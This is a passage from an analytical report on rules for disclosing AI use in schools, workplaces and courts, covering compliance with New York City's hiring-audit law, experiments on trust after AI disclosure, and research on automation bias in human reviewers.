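The EU's AI Act goes further, because it classes some uses in education as high-risk. These include software that decides admissions, evaluates what students have learned or detects cheating during tests. It is debatable whether that last category covers AI detectors that check coursework. High-risk uses at work include filtering job applications, allocating tasks based on behavior, and deciding promotions and dismissals. In the justice system, they include some tools that predict reoffending and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law.

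Three articles matter most. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, disregard their output and stop them, and it lists automation bias as a danger overseers should know about. Under Article 26, the school or employer that uses the system must assign this oversight to competent, trained people and tell people when the system is used to help make decisions about them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before introducing such a system. Article 86 gives anyone seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. None of the three articles gives that person a right to have someone reconsider the outcome.

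EU bodies also reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the act, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions. Articles 14 and 26 now apply to these uses from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its date is less clear, but it has little effect until the rules that class a system as high-risk apply.

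Some police officers now use AI to draft reports from body camera audio, and prosecutors, judges and defense lawyers rely on those reports. Since January 2026, California's SB 524 has required police agencies to label every report written fully or partly by AI and to name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings the software used.

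The preserved draft matters more than the label because a defense lawyer who gets it can see whether the officer added a detail that the recording doesn't support, or left in one that the software invented. But SB 524 sets no penalty for a missing label, and a lawyer who sees no label has little reason to ask for the draft. No rule discussed here gives litigants a similar record of a judge's own use of AI.

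### How many employers posted anything in New York City

Many of these laws are too new for anyone to know whether institutions obey them. The best evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered hiring tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary on its website and notify candidates who live in the city. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. American regulators traditionally suspect discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8.

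In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) sent 155 student investigators to look for these documents as a job seeker would. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 (4.6%) had posted an audit and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice to candidates.

The figure for audits is the better measure of compliance because the city requires employers to post the audit summary on a public website but lets them notify candidates by mail or email, which an outsider wouldn't see. The students may have missed a few summaries, but applicants would get little use from any that a trained student couldn't find.

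Nearly all the impact ratios in the audits that employers did post were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have posted their audits, since a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for anyone who wanted to sue. The law also gives auditors considerable discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an audit may leave out certain historical data, such as particular periods, if it discloses the choice, and that the rules don't settle how the auditor gets access to the algorithm or interprets the evidence. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability and the range of demographic groups among the problems they met, though their firm sells software for these audits.

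The Office of the New York State Comptroller, which audits the state's public agencies, then examined how the city enforced the law. Its report, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received two complaints about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors made test calls to the city's information line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

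So the way the students searched does not fully explain the low numbers in their study. But the word "potential" matters, because the auditors could not be sure that the companies had broken the law.

### Why an empty web page proves so little

An employer in New York City decides for itself whether its software substantially assists or replaces human discretion. If it concludes that its recruiters give the software's score no more weight than the interview, it doesn't have to post anything or tell anyone about its conclusion. Outsiders can't distinguish this employer from one that uses no software or one that is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

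The uncertainty is large. Let $c$ be the share of employers that use a covered tool and $r$ the share of those that post an audit. If nobody else posts one,

$$c \times r = \frac{18}{391} \approx 0.046.$$

If only 5% of the employers had a covered tool, 92% of those employers complied. SHRM found that 27% of American organizations were using AI in recruiting at the end of 2025. If the same share of the employers had a covered tool, only 17% of those complied. SHRM's figure includes tools that the law doesn't cover, so the true rate was probably higher. The comptroller's audit makes 92% hard to believe, but the students' data can't rule it out.

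The same problem affects enforcement that depends on complaints. Applicants who never got a notice don't know they were owed one, so they are unlikely to complain. A city that waits for complaints will receive almost none and may conclude that employers are complying. Two complaints in two years, in a city with millions of workers, is about what one would expect whether most employers obeyed the law or most ignored it.

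The other laws leave much the same decision to the employer, though Ontario's rule leaves less room for argument because it has no test of how much the AI mattered. Colorado's presumption prevents an employer from simply declaring a score unimportant, and the act requires companies to keep records for three years to show that they complied. But a company that decides its software isn't covered may keep none. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that makes a system for hiring or grading can conclude that the system isn't high-risk because it only does a minor preparatory task.

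Legislators could fix much of this with little effort by requiring every employer above a certain size to state publicly whether it uses software to score or rank applicants. A false denial is much easier to punish than silence, because a regulator only has to find the software and doesn't have to prove how heavily a recruiter relied on it.

Few legislatures have paid for anyone to check compliance. Colorado's act covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance and public benefits across the state, but it gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, on the assumption that the work requires 0.4 of a full-time employee. Until at least 2030, the attorney general must also usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Connecticut has a similar 60-day period for early violations. This is sensible for honest mistakes, but it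 also lets a company wait until someone notices, post the notice and usually pay nothing, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

### The employers' case

Employers complain about the cost and timing of these duties, definitions too vague to follow, and notices that people will ignore. Colorado's employers have a good case on timing, because the attorney general adopted the rules six weeks before the law takes effect. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The state had offered only a statement that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied that this doesn't bind future enforcement or give businesses anything to plan around.

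Crenshaw also objected that the state had published no quantitative estimate of the rules' cost. Anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis, but only within five days of the draft's publication, according to the timetable in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

The notices should be cheap. An employer that already emails its rejections can add a paragraph on the software's role, and the main expense is working out what that role is, which only has to be done once. Human reviews could cost far more. If a company rejects 10,000 applicants a year and each review takes an hour, requests from 1% of them would take 100 hours, while requests from 20% would take 2,000 hours, about one full-time job. Nobody knows which percentage is closer to the actual rate, and this is partly why Colorado makes an exception for reviews that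 aren't commercially reasonable.

The complaint about vague definitions is also fair, since even lawyers can't say what qualifies as "primarily". But the vagueness often benefits employers, because they apply the definition first and are rarely challenged. Colorado's presumption is much clearer. If the decision-maker saw the score, it counts unless the employer shows otherwise. Crenshaw asked the state to narrow the presumption, arguing that the draft went beyond the statute, which requires the output to have actually affected the outcome. That reading is reasonable, but narrowing the presumption would bring back the uncertainty. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups pressed for stronger rules.

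Notice fatigue is the tendency to stop reading notices because there are so many of them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment. An applicant who sends 80 applications is unlikely to read every statement about AI closely.

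The laws also encourage employers to disclose AI use even when there is none. An Ontario employer that uses AI without saying so risks a penalty, while one that uses no AI loses little by writing that it may use it. A cautious lawyer will therefore put the statement in every posting, and applicants would be right to ignore it because it wouldn't show which employers use AI.

Notice fatigue is a good argument against vague notices given to everyone in advance. It is a weaker argument against notices that come with a dismissal, because employees get very few of them and have an obvious reason to read them. SB 947 requires the dismissal notice to be a separate document in plain language, which should also help. A better response to notice fatigue is to keep the advance notice to a sentence and concentrate on informing people who got a bad result, roughly as Colorado does. The drawback is that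 people would be less able to plan ahead. For example, an applicant with a disability may need to know about a timed video test before she takes it.

### Whether notices have led anyone to object

No published study appears to track whether people who receive a legally required notice go on to complain, appeal or get a decision changed. The closest evidence is the two complaints in New York City, but the comptroller's figures don't show that a notice prompted either one.

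The people in the best-known disputes mostly learned about the software without an official notice. Kyle Behm learned from a friend, and Ella Stapleton from her professor's mistake. Loomis objected to a score that the court had disclosed, but no AI law required that disclosure. These cases show that people who find out sometimes fight back, but not that an official notice has the same effect, since a friend's tip about a red score is much more alarming than a line at the bottom of a job posting.

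The lack of evidence doesn't prove that notices are useless either, because there were few notices for anyone to react to. Only 13 of the 391 employers had posted one where the students could find it. Colorado may produce better evidence. From January 2028, its attorney general must report every year how many enforcement actions the office brought and how many companies it gave time to correct a violation. The report doesn't have to include how many rejected people asked for a human review or how many decisions changed as a result, although companies that follow the rules should have the records to count both.

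## How people react when told that AI judged or taught them

Researchers have run many experiments on how people feel and behave when they learn that AI judged or taught them. Supporters of disclosure often assume that it strengthens the relationship between an authority and the people under it. If disclosure weakens that relationship instead, a teacher might have a better reason to keep quiet about using AI than avoiding embarrassment.

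### What happens when a professor admits to AI grading

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports the best-known evidence against openness. In all 13 of its experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people, participants trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who didn't. Glessmer, in *Currently readin Schilke & Reimann (2025) on "The transparency dilemma*, describes the experiment on grading. Some students learned that a teacher had used AI to grade a test, some learned that a human assistant had helped, and some heard nothing about help. Trust was lower in the AI group than in either of the others, including the human-assistant group, which shows that students weren't just objecting to a teacher who delegates.

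In *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, a release from the researchers' university, Ober (2025) reports that students' trust in the professor fell by 16%. This probably means that the average trust rating was lower, such as 4.2 instead of 5 on a seven-point scale, not that one student in six stopped trusting the professor.

Trust fell even when people read softer disclosures, such as that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed its output. Calling AI "just a tool" didn't prevent the loss of trust either, according to EGADE's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*. Trust fell less, but still fell, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. Whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory made no difference.

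However, trust fell even further when somebody else revealed the AI use. Let $d$ be the trust a professor loses by disclosing, $e$ the trust she loses if someone exposes her, and $q$ the chance of exposure. Silence costs her less on average only if

$$q < \frac{d}{e}.$$

If disclosing AI use lowers trust in a lecturer by 16 points and being exposed lowers it by 24, staying silent loses less trust on average only when the chance of exposure is below two in three. A lecturer who uses AI on a dozen assignments, with a 10% chance of discovery each time, exceeds that threshold, with a 72% chance that somebody finds out. Both Marie and the Northeastern student found out from text that their professors had left in by mistake.

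### Why openness about AI looks improper

Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust through legitimacy, the perception that someone is acting properly for their role. People expect a professor to grade with her own judgment, so when she discloses that she used AI, they learn that she has departed from that role. Glessmer summarizes the argument as saying that people gain only a little trust by following the rules but lose a lot by breaking them. The professor therefore loses much more trust for using AI than she gains for disclosing it.

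This account fits the odd finding that people trusted a person who used AI less than they trusted AI doing the same task alone. If they had worried only about the software's mistakes, adding a person should not have lowered their trust. But a professor, unlike software, has a duty to do the grading personally.

To learn more about what bothers people, Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in personnel who says she has started using ChatGPT to screen and shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate. They wrote that it was unusual, that she was "taking the easy route", or that she might not see the real person behind an application. In a second experiment, disclosure made people's behavior seem less typical, which made them seem less committed and authentic, and so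 less trustworthy. The same pattern appeared in a further experiment.

The written answers are weaker evidence than the experiments because the questions steered people. One question defined moral appropriateness partly as sincerity, so its answers were predictably about authenticity. The order of the steps is also less certain than the loss of trust, because the second experiment varied only whether someone disclosed AI use.

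If this account is right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal. Schilke and Reimann say in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that they don't know whether it will. Norms already seem divided, since 54 people had no concerns about the personnel manager. Grading with AI is still unusual among American teachers, so a professor who admits to it now probably loses more trust than she would if most of her colleagues did it openly.

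### What the students in the Turkish trial reacted to

Trust ratings don't measure whether students learn less, but the Turkish trial of an AI teaching assistant did measure learning. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomized 85 subject departments in 14 schools. They randomized departments rather than individual teachers because teachers in a department often share materials, according to *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, a newsletter article on the trial. Teachers had an hour of training, and some of those with the tool also got emails encouraging them to use it.

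Students' intrinsic motivation (their interest in and enjoyment of the subject) fell by 0.11 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and the 46th percentile. Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good* reports that under teachers whose students had done worse before the trial, achievement fell by 0.129 standard deviations and confidence by 0.183. These effects are small, and the researchers didn't measure motivation at the start, so they couldn't check whether the groups began equally motivated. Many students also scored near the top of the exams, which makes differences harder to detect.

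The trial randomized access to the tool, not what students knew about it. Neither Barshay nor Kirschner mentions any announcement to students. Some may have recognized the style of a chatbot, and others may have had no idea. To see why this matters, let $Y(u,k)$ be a student's motivation, where $u$ is 1 if the teacher uses AI and 0 if not, and $k$ is 1 if the student believes the teacher uses it. The difference between a class that uses AI and knows it and a class that does neither is

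$$Y(1,1)-Y(0,0) = \underbrace{[Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)]}_{\text{effect of use}} + \underbrace{[Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)]}_{\text{effect of knowing}}.$$

The trial measured the combined effect of teachers using AI and students knowing about it, and this effect was diluted because teachers in the control group could use other AI tools. If the use of AI caused the harm, disclosure would not change how dull the lessons were, and the remedy would be better preparation. If students' knowledge of it caused the harm, a duty to disclose could make their motivation worse.

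The teachers' use of the tool seems the more likely cause. About two-thirds of their conversations with it were about producing materials, and the median conversation contained only two prompts, so teachers may have accepted much of the output unchanged. But Sungu and his colleagues didn't observe lessons or examine the materials, so this is a guess.

AI can also improve teaching when the teacher stays involved. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), Lu, Ju and colleagues tested a tool that suggests comments to teaching assistants in an American economics course with 354 students. The software left the final comment boxes empty, so an assistant had to adopt, edit or dismiss each suggestion. Students who got this feedback wrote better revisions than students whose assistants worked without AI. The difference was about half a standard deviation, roughly the distance from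 the 50th to the 70th percentile. Scores on a later test did not differ between the groups, so the evidence that the feedback improved the essays is clearer than the evidence that it improved the students' knowledge of economics.

### The same feedback with a different label

To isolate the effect of knowing that AI was involved, researchers have to keep the work the same and change what people believe about its source. Morris and Maes (2026) did this in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, with 148 adults taking an online creative coding tutorial. A language model wrote all the feedback. One group was told that the feedback came from AI and received it after five seconds. A second group was told the same but waited a minute. A third group also waited a minute but was told that a human teaching assistant had written it.

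People who believed their feedback came from an assistant spent more time on the tasks (by 0.61 standard deviations) than people who waited as long for feedback labeled as AI. But 23 of the 50 people in the assistant group didn't believe the label. They spent less time (by 0.70 standard deviations) and wrote simpler code than people who were openly given AI feedback. Weighted by group size, the two effects on time nearly cancel out, so the false label seems to have added almost no time overall.

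This evidence is only suggestive. The gain among believers fell just short of the strict statistical threshold that Morris and Maes had preset, and they had not planned the comparison with disbelievers as a main test. People also sorted themselves into the two groups, although the groups looked similar beforehand. Still, the result should worry a lecturer who sends out AI comments under her own name and expects students to believe she wrote them.

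A smaller experiment, *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), reversed the deception by having a human tutor pose as an AI. Each of 27 computing students had two text-chat sessions with the same tutor, but was told that one was with a human and the other with an AI. Students gave the "human" higher median ratings for enjoyment and personal connection, but no difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The experiment probably had too few students to detect a small effect. In interviews, students often doubted that an AI could care about them and found its praise artificial. Yet some found the session with the supposed human stressful because they worried about making mistakes or asking too many questions.

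Other results are mixed. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly labeled messages written by AI, and 73% of people preferred the one labeled as the teacher's. It also cites research in which students trusted AI feedback more than a teacher's. Vu and colleagues cite a study in which students rated AI feedback lower once they learned its source, especially for genuineness. They also cite a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) that found no significant overall difference between AI and human feedback in learning or in students' perceptions. The feedback it compared differed in content as well as source, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the label.

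Outside education, too, disclosing AI use does not always lower trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reached this conclusion by comparing news articles that carried no AI disclosure, one line or a detailed statement. About two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version. But readers can switch to another newspaper, so they are a poor guide to how students or defendants would react.

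The evidence that an AI label lowers people's opinion of the person who used the AI is fairly strong, although much of it comes from the same two researchers. The evidence that a label makes students learn less is weak.

### Which decisions people think AI can make fairly

People object more to some uses of algorithms at work than to others. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee asked people to judge decisions by a human manager or an algorithm. They thought the algorithm was as fair as the manager at assigning work and setting schedules, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. The first two tasks roughly amount to instructing people, and the last two to judging them. The results suggest that an employer risks less by disclosing AI use in shift scheduling than in appraisals, though the study predates ChatGPT and opinions may have changed.

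Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), found that laypeople considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge, other things being equal. This gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand. In some comparisons, people thought an AI process with these features was no less fair than a human one without them. So at least some of the unfairness people see in an AI judge comes from features a court can change. But the participants were reading about other people's cases, and someone who has just lost their own case might be harder to satisfy.

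Explanations may do less for students. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) reports that students thought an automated grader was more accurate when it was transparent, but were no more willing to let it grade them on a test. These students already trusted such graders more than students in earlier research had, which may have left less room for their trust to increase. Or students may accept that a grader is accurate but still want a person to decide when the mark counts.

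### How applicants behave when they expect an AI assessor

Telling people in advance that AI will assess them can change the behavior the authority wants to assess. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report 12 studies with 13,342 people, mostly on hiring and college admissions. When people expected AI to assess them, they presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive, because they assumed AI values analysis.

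In a pilot study, researchers advertised the same event-planning job twice on a freelancing website. One advertisement said that AI would assess applications and the other that a human would. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), averaging 4.41 when told AI would assess them and 4.02 when told a human would. The researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment, but controlled experiments gave the same result, including one in which people's answers determined whether they got into a research pool.

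Another experiment included people who described themselves without any assessment. They rated their analytical thinking at 5.42 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected AI. So people adjusted their answers for human assessors too, but more than twice as much for AI. If an employer had accepted only those who scored above 6, 27% of participants would have passed with an AI assessor and failed with a human one. Some of this difference is probably ordinary variation, since people rarely answer two surveys identically.

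When applicants change how they describe themselves because AI will assess them, it could hurt both them and the employer. Suppose a care home wants staff who notice when a resident is upset, and uses AI to screen applications. An applicant who is good at this may not mention it because she thinks software only rewards logic. The care home then rejects her because her application doesn't show the skill it wants.

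Withholding disclosure wouldn't stop applicants from adjusting their behavior, because they guess how they are being assessed. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test. The company hadn't said who or what assessed them, but on average they suspected that an algorithm did most of it. Those who suspected this more strongly reported adjusting their behavior slightly more.

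Telling applicants that a human would make the final decision reduced their tendency to present themselves as more analytical to AI, but didn't remove it. Asking them to consider why their assumption about AI might be wrong worked better, and their answers became similar to those of people who expected a human. Applicants who were told outright that it was wrong to think algorithms can't process emotions and intuition overcorrected, and presented themselves as less analytical than they did for a human.

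A bare notice, such as the statement Ontario requires in job postings, therefore gives applicants a reason to change their answers without telling them what the employer wants. The employer should also say what the software assesses. Vredenburgh thinks people need this information to plan, and here it benefits the employer too. The description must be accurate, because the overcorrection shows that people will also adjust to a misleading hint.

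### Whether lost trust is a reason to keep quiet

Schilke and Reimann's finding that disclosing AI use lowers trust may not be a good reason for a professor to say nothing. Students who hear nothing will usually assume that a human graded the test. If she used AI, part of their trust rests on a mistake, and losing that part is not obviously a harm.

Whether students are right to trust a lecturer less for using AI depends on how she used it. One lecturer may read every essay, choose the mark and have AI tidy the comments, while another pastes in the essays and forwards whatever comes back. Students have good reason to trust the second less, but not the first. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), an interview study, one student made this distinction, accepting AI wording if it conveyed the teacher's own reading of the work but rejecting feedback that a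 teacher had pasted without reading. One of the teachers had expected students to object to any use of AI. One student can't speak for the rest, but the distinction is sensible and suggests that a disclosure should say who read the essay.

A careless lecturer can write "I reviewed every comment" just as a careful one can, and students can't tell the two apart. This may be part of why, in the experiments, claims of human review did not prevent the loss of trust. A careful lecturer could show that she did the work by offering to talk through an essay in person, which is hard to do well without having read it.

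Disclosure can help people even when it lowers their trust in the authority. A student who knows that AI wrote her lecture notes may check a strange definition against the textbook, and a driver who doubts his score may ask for his attendance records. Both are better off if they find a mistake.

The best reply is that needless distrust also harms the people being judged or taught. Students who dismiss good feedback because AI helped write it miss the improvement in revisions that Lu and colleagues found. A driver who dismisses a correct warning about a flooded road as another computer error may be injured or killed. Schilke and Reimann's 2026 article cites research showing that when trust falls, people share less information and give less weight to other people's guidance. Teachers and managers rely on people to share information and heed guidance.

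Telling students that AI helped write their feedback can lead them to ignore sound comments, but it can also help them catch wrong ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 comments are sound and 10 are wrong, and that disclosure leads students to ignore nine of the sound comments and catch five of the wrong ones. Disclosure is then worthwhile if following a wrong comment is more than 1.8 times as bad as ignoring a sound one. That is probably true of a false definition that will come up in the exam, but it may not be true of bad advice about style. Disclosure becomes less useful as AI makes fewer mistakes, unless students want to know for other reasons, such as not wanting to be deceived.

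This reply works best against labels on trivial uses of AI, where students gain little from being suspicious. It is a poor defense of never disclosing AI use, because students who are told nothing can still suspect it. Vu and colleagues cite research in which suspicion alone made messages seem less supportive. If nobody discloses anything, a teacher who writes every comment herself may lose trust because her colleagues use AI. Reliable disclosure would protect her, since students could take an unlabeled comment as evidence that she wrote it.

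Lecturers who choose to disclose their AI use put themselves at a disadvantage to colleagues who stay silent. A general rule would remove this disadvantage only if people obeyed it, and New York City's employers show how easily they may not. Schilke and Reimann suggest enforcing disclosure with AI detectors, which Glessmer calls questionable. A university that wouldn't punish a student based only on a detector's result shouldn't punish a lecturer that way either. If the university's marking platform has built-in AI, the platform could automatically record when a lecturer uses it and add a disclosure label, but this would miss lecturers who paste essays into a separate chatbot.

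## Why human reviewers miss machine errors, and what helps

A lecturer who marks with AI can promise students that she checks every result, and several laws on automated decisions rely on such checks. The check protects students much less if she rarely notices the software's errors. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1990s, at first mostly with people flying simulated aircraft.

A reviewer who relies on software can make an error of commission, by following wrong advice, or an error of omission, by missing something the software didn't flag. If marking software suggests 48 for an essay worth 65 and the lecturer approves it, she commits an error of commission. If attendance software doesn't flag that a driver's absence was protected leave, and her manager doesn't check, he commits an error of omission. Omissions are harder to find afterward because the file contains no bad recommendation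 for anyone to question.

### What the flight simulators showed

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people fly a simulated aircraft with or without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 80 students volunteered, and half of them had the aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and students who had only the instruments outperformed those who also had the aid. Students with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them, and they followed its recommendations even when these contradicted the instruments, which were always right.

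*Automation*, a report from the same line of research, compared how people handled identical events with and without an aid. People with the aid did modestly better when it worked, but when it failed to alert them, they missed events that people without it caught, so general carelessness can't explain those errors.

Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues also tested professional pilots, who made errors of both kinds. When the pilots described their decisions afterward, they tended to remember warning signs they had expected to see but that had never appeared. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a reviewer's own account. A manager may honestly remember comparing a recommendation with the attendance log when she only glanced at the recommendation.

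### Attention, workload and blame

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, links automation bias to complacency, which means monitoring a system less closely than one should. Complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it.

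Paying less attention to reliable software is often sensible. If a manager has 200 timesheets to review and a broken forklift to deal with, and the software is nearly always right about attendance, rechecking every entry would waste her morning. But if she doesn't, she will miss the entry that is wrong, and the worker it concerns can't tell that nobody checked it.

Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* lists workload and the reliability of the automation among the factors that affect monitoring. More reliable software can make people worse at monitoring it, since a reviewer who hasn't seen a mistake for months has little reason to expect one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with software that was constantly very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

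Reviewers are more likely to miss machine errors under time pressure, because agreeing with a recommendation usually takes less time than checking it. Nevada's plan for five-minute benefits rulings carries this risk.

Reviewers may also agree with the software to avoid blame. If a judge releases a defendant with a high risk score and he robs someone, everyone can see that she ignored a warning. If she jails him, nobody can show that he would have stayed out of trouble. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Leaving the machine's answer alone may therefore feel safer than changing it.

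Making reviewers answer for their work could counter this, but the evidence is mixed. Telling the pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference, although pilots who felt personally accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reported that students made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. So holding a manager responsible for accurate dismissals may help, but probably not if her own boss mostly asks how quickly she clears the queue.

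### How far biased advice moves people who screen résumés

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct racial bias in hiring recommendations. They analyzed the choices of 528 people in the United States who took part online. In each round, participants had up to four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two white and two from one other racial group, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Names and memberships of student or heritage groups indicated each candidate's race. Everyone did the task once without AI and three times with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

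Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations were moderately biased, at a level Wilson and colleagues based on the behavior of real language models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. When the AI was severely biased, recommending only white candidates or only non-white ones, participants favored the recommended group about 90% of the time for well-paid jobs such as construction manager, so they corrected only a little of the bias.

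Participants who had a low opinion of the AI's recommendations could still be influenced by them. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favor white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Those who called the recommendations unimportant mostly ignored them when the bias matched common stereotypes but followed them when it contradicted those stereotypes, perhaps because they recognized only the familiar kind of bias. Because these comparisons were exploratory, they are weaker evidence about which reviewers are most at risk than about whether dismissive reviewers can be influenced at all.

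The participants also had an unusually difficult task because the candidates were equally qualified. Choosing two white candidates and one Black one was never a mistake in itself, and the bias became clear only over many shortlists. A recruiter who reviews one shortlist at a time has the same problem. She might catch software that recommends an unqualified applicant but still let through a racial preference that she would reject if she saw the totals across many shortlists. Human review of single cases therefore can't replace the kind of audit that revealed the disparities in the Stanford hiring study.

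### Following advice that fits what one already thinks

People don't always trust an algorithm more than a person. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and told them it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Those who were told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it.

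In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were readier to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether an algorithm or an expert had made it. The researchers call this selective adherence. They did not find it in a third experiment, conducted with Dutch civil servants soon after a scandal over an algorithm that had helped officials wrongly accuse families of childcare benefit fraud. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This research therefore does not prove that officials follow stereotyped advice, though it shows that other people sometimes do.

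In *'Just like I thought'*, Dutch police officers using a realistic mock system for predictive policing were similarly selective. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Reviewers may therefore catch the errors that surprise them and miss those that match what they already believe. If the delivery driver's manager already thinks she is unreliable, a falsely low attendance score will look right to him.

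### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues tested whether training helps. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point had to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each. After answering, they usually received a recommendation, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under, all with some university education, who had done the same task in nine countries in 2022.

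In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong AI advice, the predicted rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

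The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion looks doubtful because the paper's total seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice, close to the paper's total of 1,592 for the public. If so, someone who was right, received matching advice and kept their answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

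The result on wrong advice is more convincing, but training may not explain it. Cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, while the public identified 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference in how the groups responded to wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but the cadets had also chosen a military career and took part three years after the public did.

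### Whether experts do better at their own work

Many experiments on automation bias use people who have no stake in the task. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine asked crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they may accept an AI's answer without much thought. Another two of the nine studies gave experts tasks unrelated to their jobs.

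All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks like their own, and other studies that did the same found much weaker evidence of bias. The effect may therefore be smaller in experts, which is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that they are susceptible too. But the survey covers few studies, and they differ in more than the participants' expertise. Most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking something in front of them. A judge estimating whether a defendant will reoffend may therefore rely on software more than a teacher checking its count of spelling mistakes does.

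Experts also work with the same software hundreds of times, and most experiments end too early to show how this affects them. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behavior over repeated use. A reviewer might grow complacent, start ignoring alerts because there are too many, or learn when the software is reliable. A trial that averages all of a reviewer's decisions can't distinguish between these effects.

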